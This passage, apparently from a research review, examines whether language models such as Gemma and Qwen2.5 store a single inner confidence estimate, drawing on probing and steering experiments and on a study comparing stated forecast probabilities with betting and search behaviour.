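Kumaran also trained probes on two Gemma models, using activations from just after the answer and before any mention of abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 in Gemma 4 31B and 0.95 in Gemma 3 27B. Probes for correctness reached only 0.66 and 0.64. The decision and correctness directions were almost perpendicular in both models.

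This is evidence that the model had already stored something, because it had not yet seen the abstention prompt. However, the activations contain everything the model needs to work out its decision later, so a probe might predict that decision before the model has computed it. But the same kind of probe reached only 0.68 in Gemma 4 at the end of the question, before the options. Most of the predictive information appeared after that point, so the wording of the question alone can't explain the probe's success.

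The Gemma 3 result is some evidence against the narrower single-quantity hypothesis. The label, the number and token probability together predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the probe. If the reports and the decision depend on the same estimate, the reports must reflect it very poorly. In Gemma 4, the three measures predicted the decision much better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

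Kumaran's steering experiment in Gemma 4 comes closest to testing one intervention across formats. Kumaran built one vector from answers with high and low confidence labels and another from answers with high and low token probability. Their cosine similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers of interest. Kumaran removed from each vector the part it shared with the other, then added the remainder while Gemma was deciding whether to abstain. Steering towards low confidence with the label vector raised the abstention rate, so a direction found with one format affected behaviour under another. This favours a component shared across formats, but the token-probability vector also shifted the decision, which favours more than one component.

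In Gemma 3, the two vectors were too similar (cosine similarity of about 0.80) for Kumaran to separate them usefully. The number of distinct quantities may therefore differ between models, even within one family.

These results all concern average abstention rates. To test whether labels and numbers share a stored estimate, a researcher could swap activations after the answer, as in the storage experiments, using one set of donors that differ only in their labels and another that differ only in their numbers. If there is one estimate, both swaps should move both reports in the same direction. If there are two, the first swap should mainly change the label and the second mainly the number. If the model computes its report only when asked, neither swap should change either report much.

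### Bets and searches

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared what seven models stated with what they did. In the main experiment, the models gave probabilities for future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then saw the market's odds and placed a bet to maximise either their expected return or the expected logarithm of their money. A model that gives an event a 60% chance when the market's odds imply 75% should bet against it, because by the model's own estimate that bet is underpriced.

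The models' bets matched their stated beliefs at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against those beliefs more often than not. Yet each model's bets under the two goals agreed about 90% of the time. The models seem to have several inner confidences, with the belief prompt measuring one and the betting prompt another.

Updating on the market odds wouldn't justify the reversals. A rational forecaster who sees a market price of 75% may raise their estimate from 60% to 70%, but should still bet against the event at that price. A simpler explanation is that the models ignored the price and bet on whichever outcome seemed more likely. They would then make the same bet under both goals without having a second belief. To check whether the models could bet correctly at all, Pal and colleagues offered them a fair coin at the wrong odds, and nearly every model chose the correct side. This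 shows that the models could compare a probability with a price when the probability was obvious, but not that they did so when they had to estimate the probability.

A second experiment is closer to ordinary confidence reports. The models answered trivia questions and gave their confidence. In a separate conversation, they could use a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct, but only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues found that most models had only a moderate tendency to search less often when they were more confident, and that for Mistral Small the rank correlation between stated confidence and searching was about zero.

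Well-calibrated models didn't always behave consistently. Across the experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, though this estimate is very imprecise because it comes from seven models. The study gives critics good reason to doubt that stated confidence guides action. It is weaker evidence about whether a model has a single inner confidence, because an agent can have one clear belief and act on it badly.

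### Three signals in the Qwen2.5 audit

Ghosh and colleagues compared labels with a probe and with agreement among ten sampled answers. They measured the resolution of each signal on the 842 questions that had all three. To calculate resolution, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Because 28% of answers were correct, a perfect signal would have a resolution of about 0.202.

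| Signal | Resolution | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.064 | 31% |
| Probe | 0.052 | 25% |
| Label | 0.032 | 16% |

Someone who doubts that the model has a single inner confidence can cite these gaps and the pooled rank correlation of 0.086 between stated confidence and the probe's output.

The rise in correlation to 0.83 after calibration doesn't support the idea of a single inner confidence, because it mostly reflects differences in difficulty between question sets. If both signals were pure noise, calibrating them separately for each model and question set could at best replace every value with the model's accuracy on that set, such as 0.10 for hard questions and 0.70 for easy ones. The two calibrated signals would then be identical, with a pooled correlation of 1, even though neither could distinguish between questions within a set.

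The 0.086 is not strong evidence for the critic either, because the probe did not estimate whether the particular answer was right. A model could have a single stored confidence in its answer that this probe wasn't built to find.

### Storage and disagreement in Qwen2.5 7B

The storage experiments also worked in Qwen 2.5 7B, but the audit, which includes 7B models, found almost no agreement between formats. It seems odd that a model would store its confidence and then report it so inconsistently.

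The audit covered both the base and the instruction-trained version. The storage experiments probably used the instruction-trained one, because they needed a model that would choose sensibly among ten labels. Even if the model is the same, the results cover different things. The Qwen storage experiments used only labels, and the audit's 0.126 is a figure for several models, with no separate value for the 7B instruction-trained version.

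Both results would be easiest to explain if the model stored several quantities. The label could depend on one quantity stored after the answer and the number on another, and each quantity could be stable.

One stored quantity can also explain these results if the label reflects it well and the number hardly reflects it. This is plausible because the audit's numbers were so saturated. Pooling, or something similar, would then have to explain the negative correlation between the number and the decision to answer.

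A pure version of the third hypothesis can't explain why changing activations after the answer affected Qwen's labels, but a mixed version can. Qwen might read a stored estimate when it chooses a label and produce "95" mostly out of habit when asked for a number. The audit's raw outputs are public, so researchers could first check whether the 7B instruction-trained model's labels and numbers disagree as much as the pooled figure suggests.
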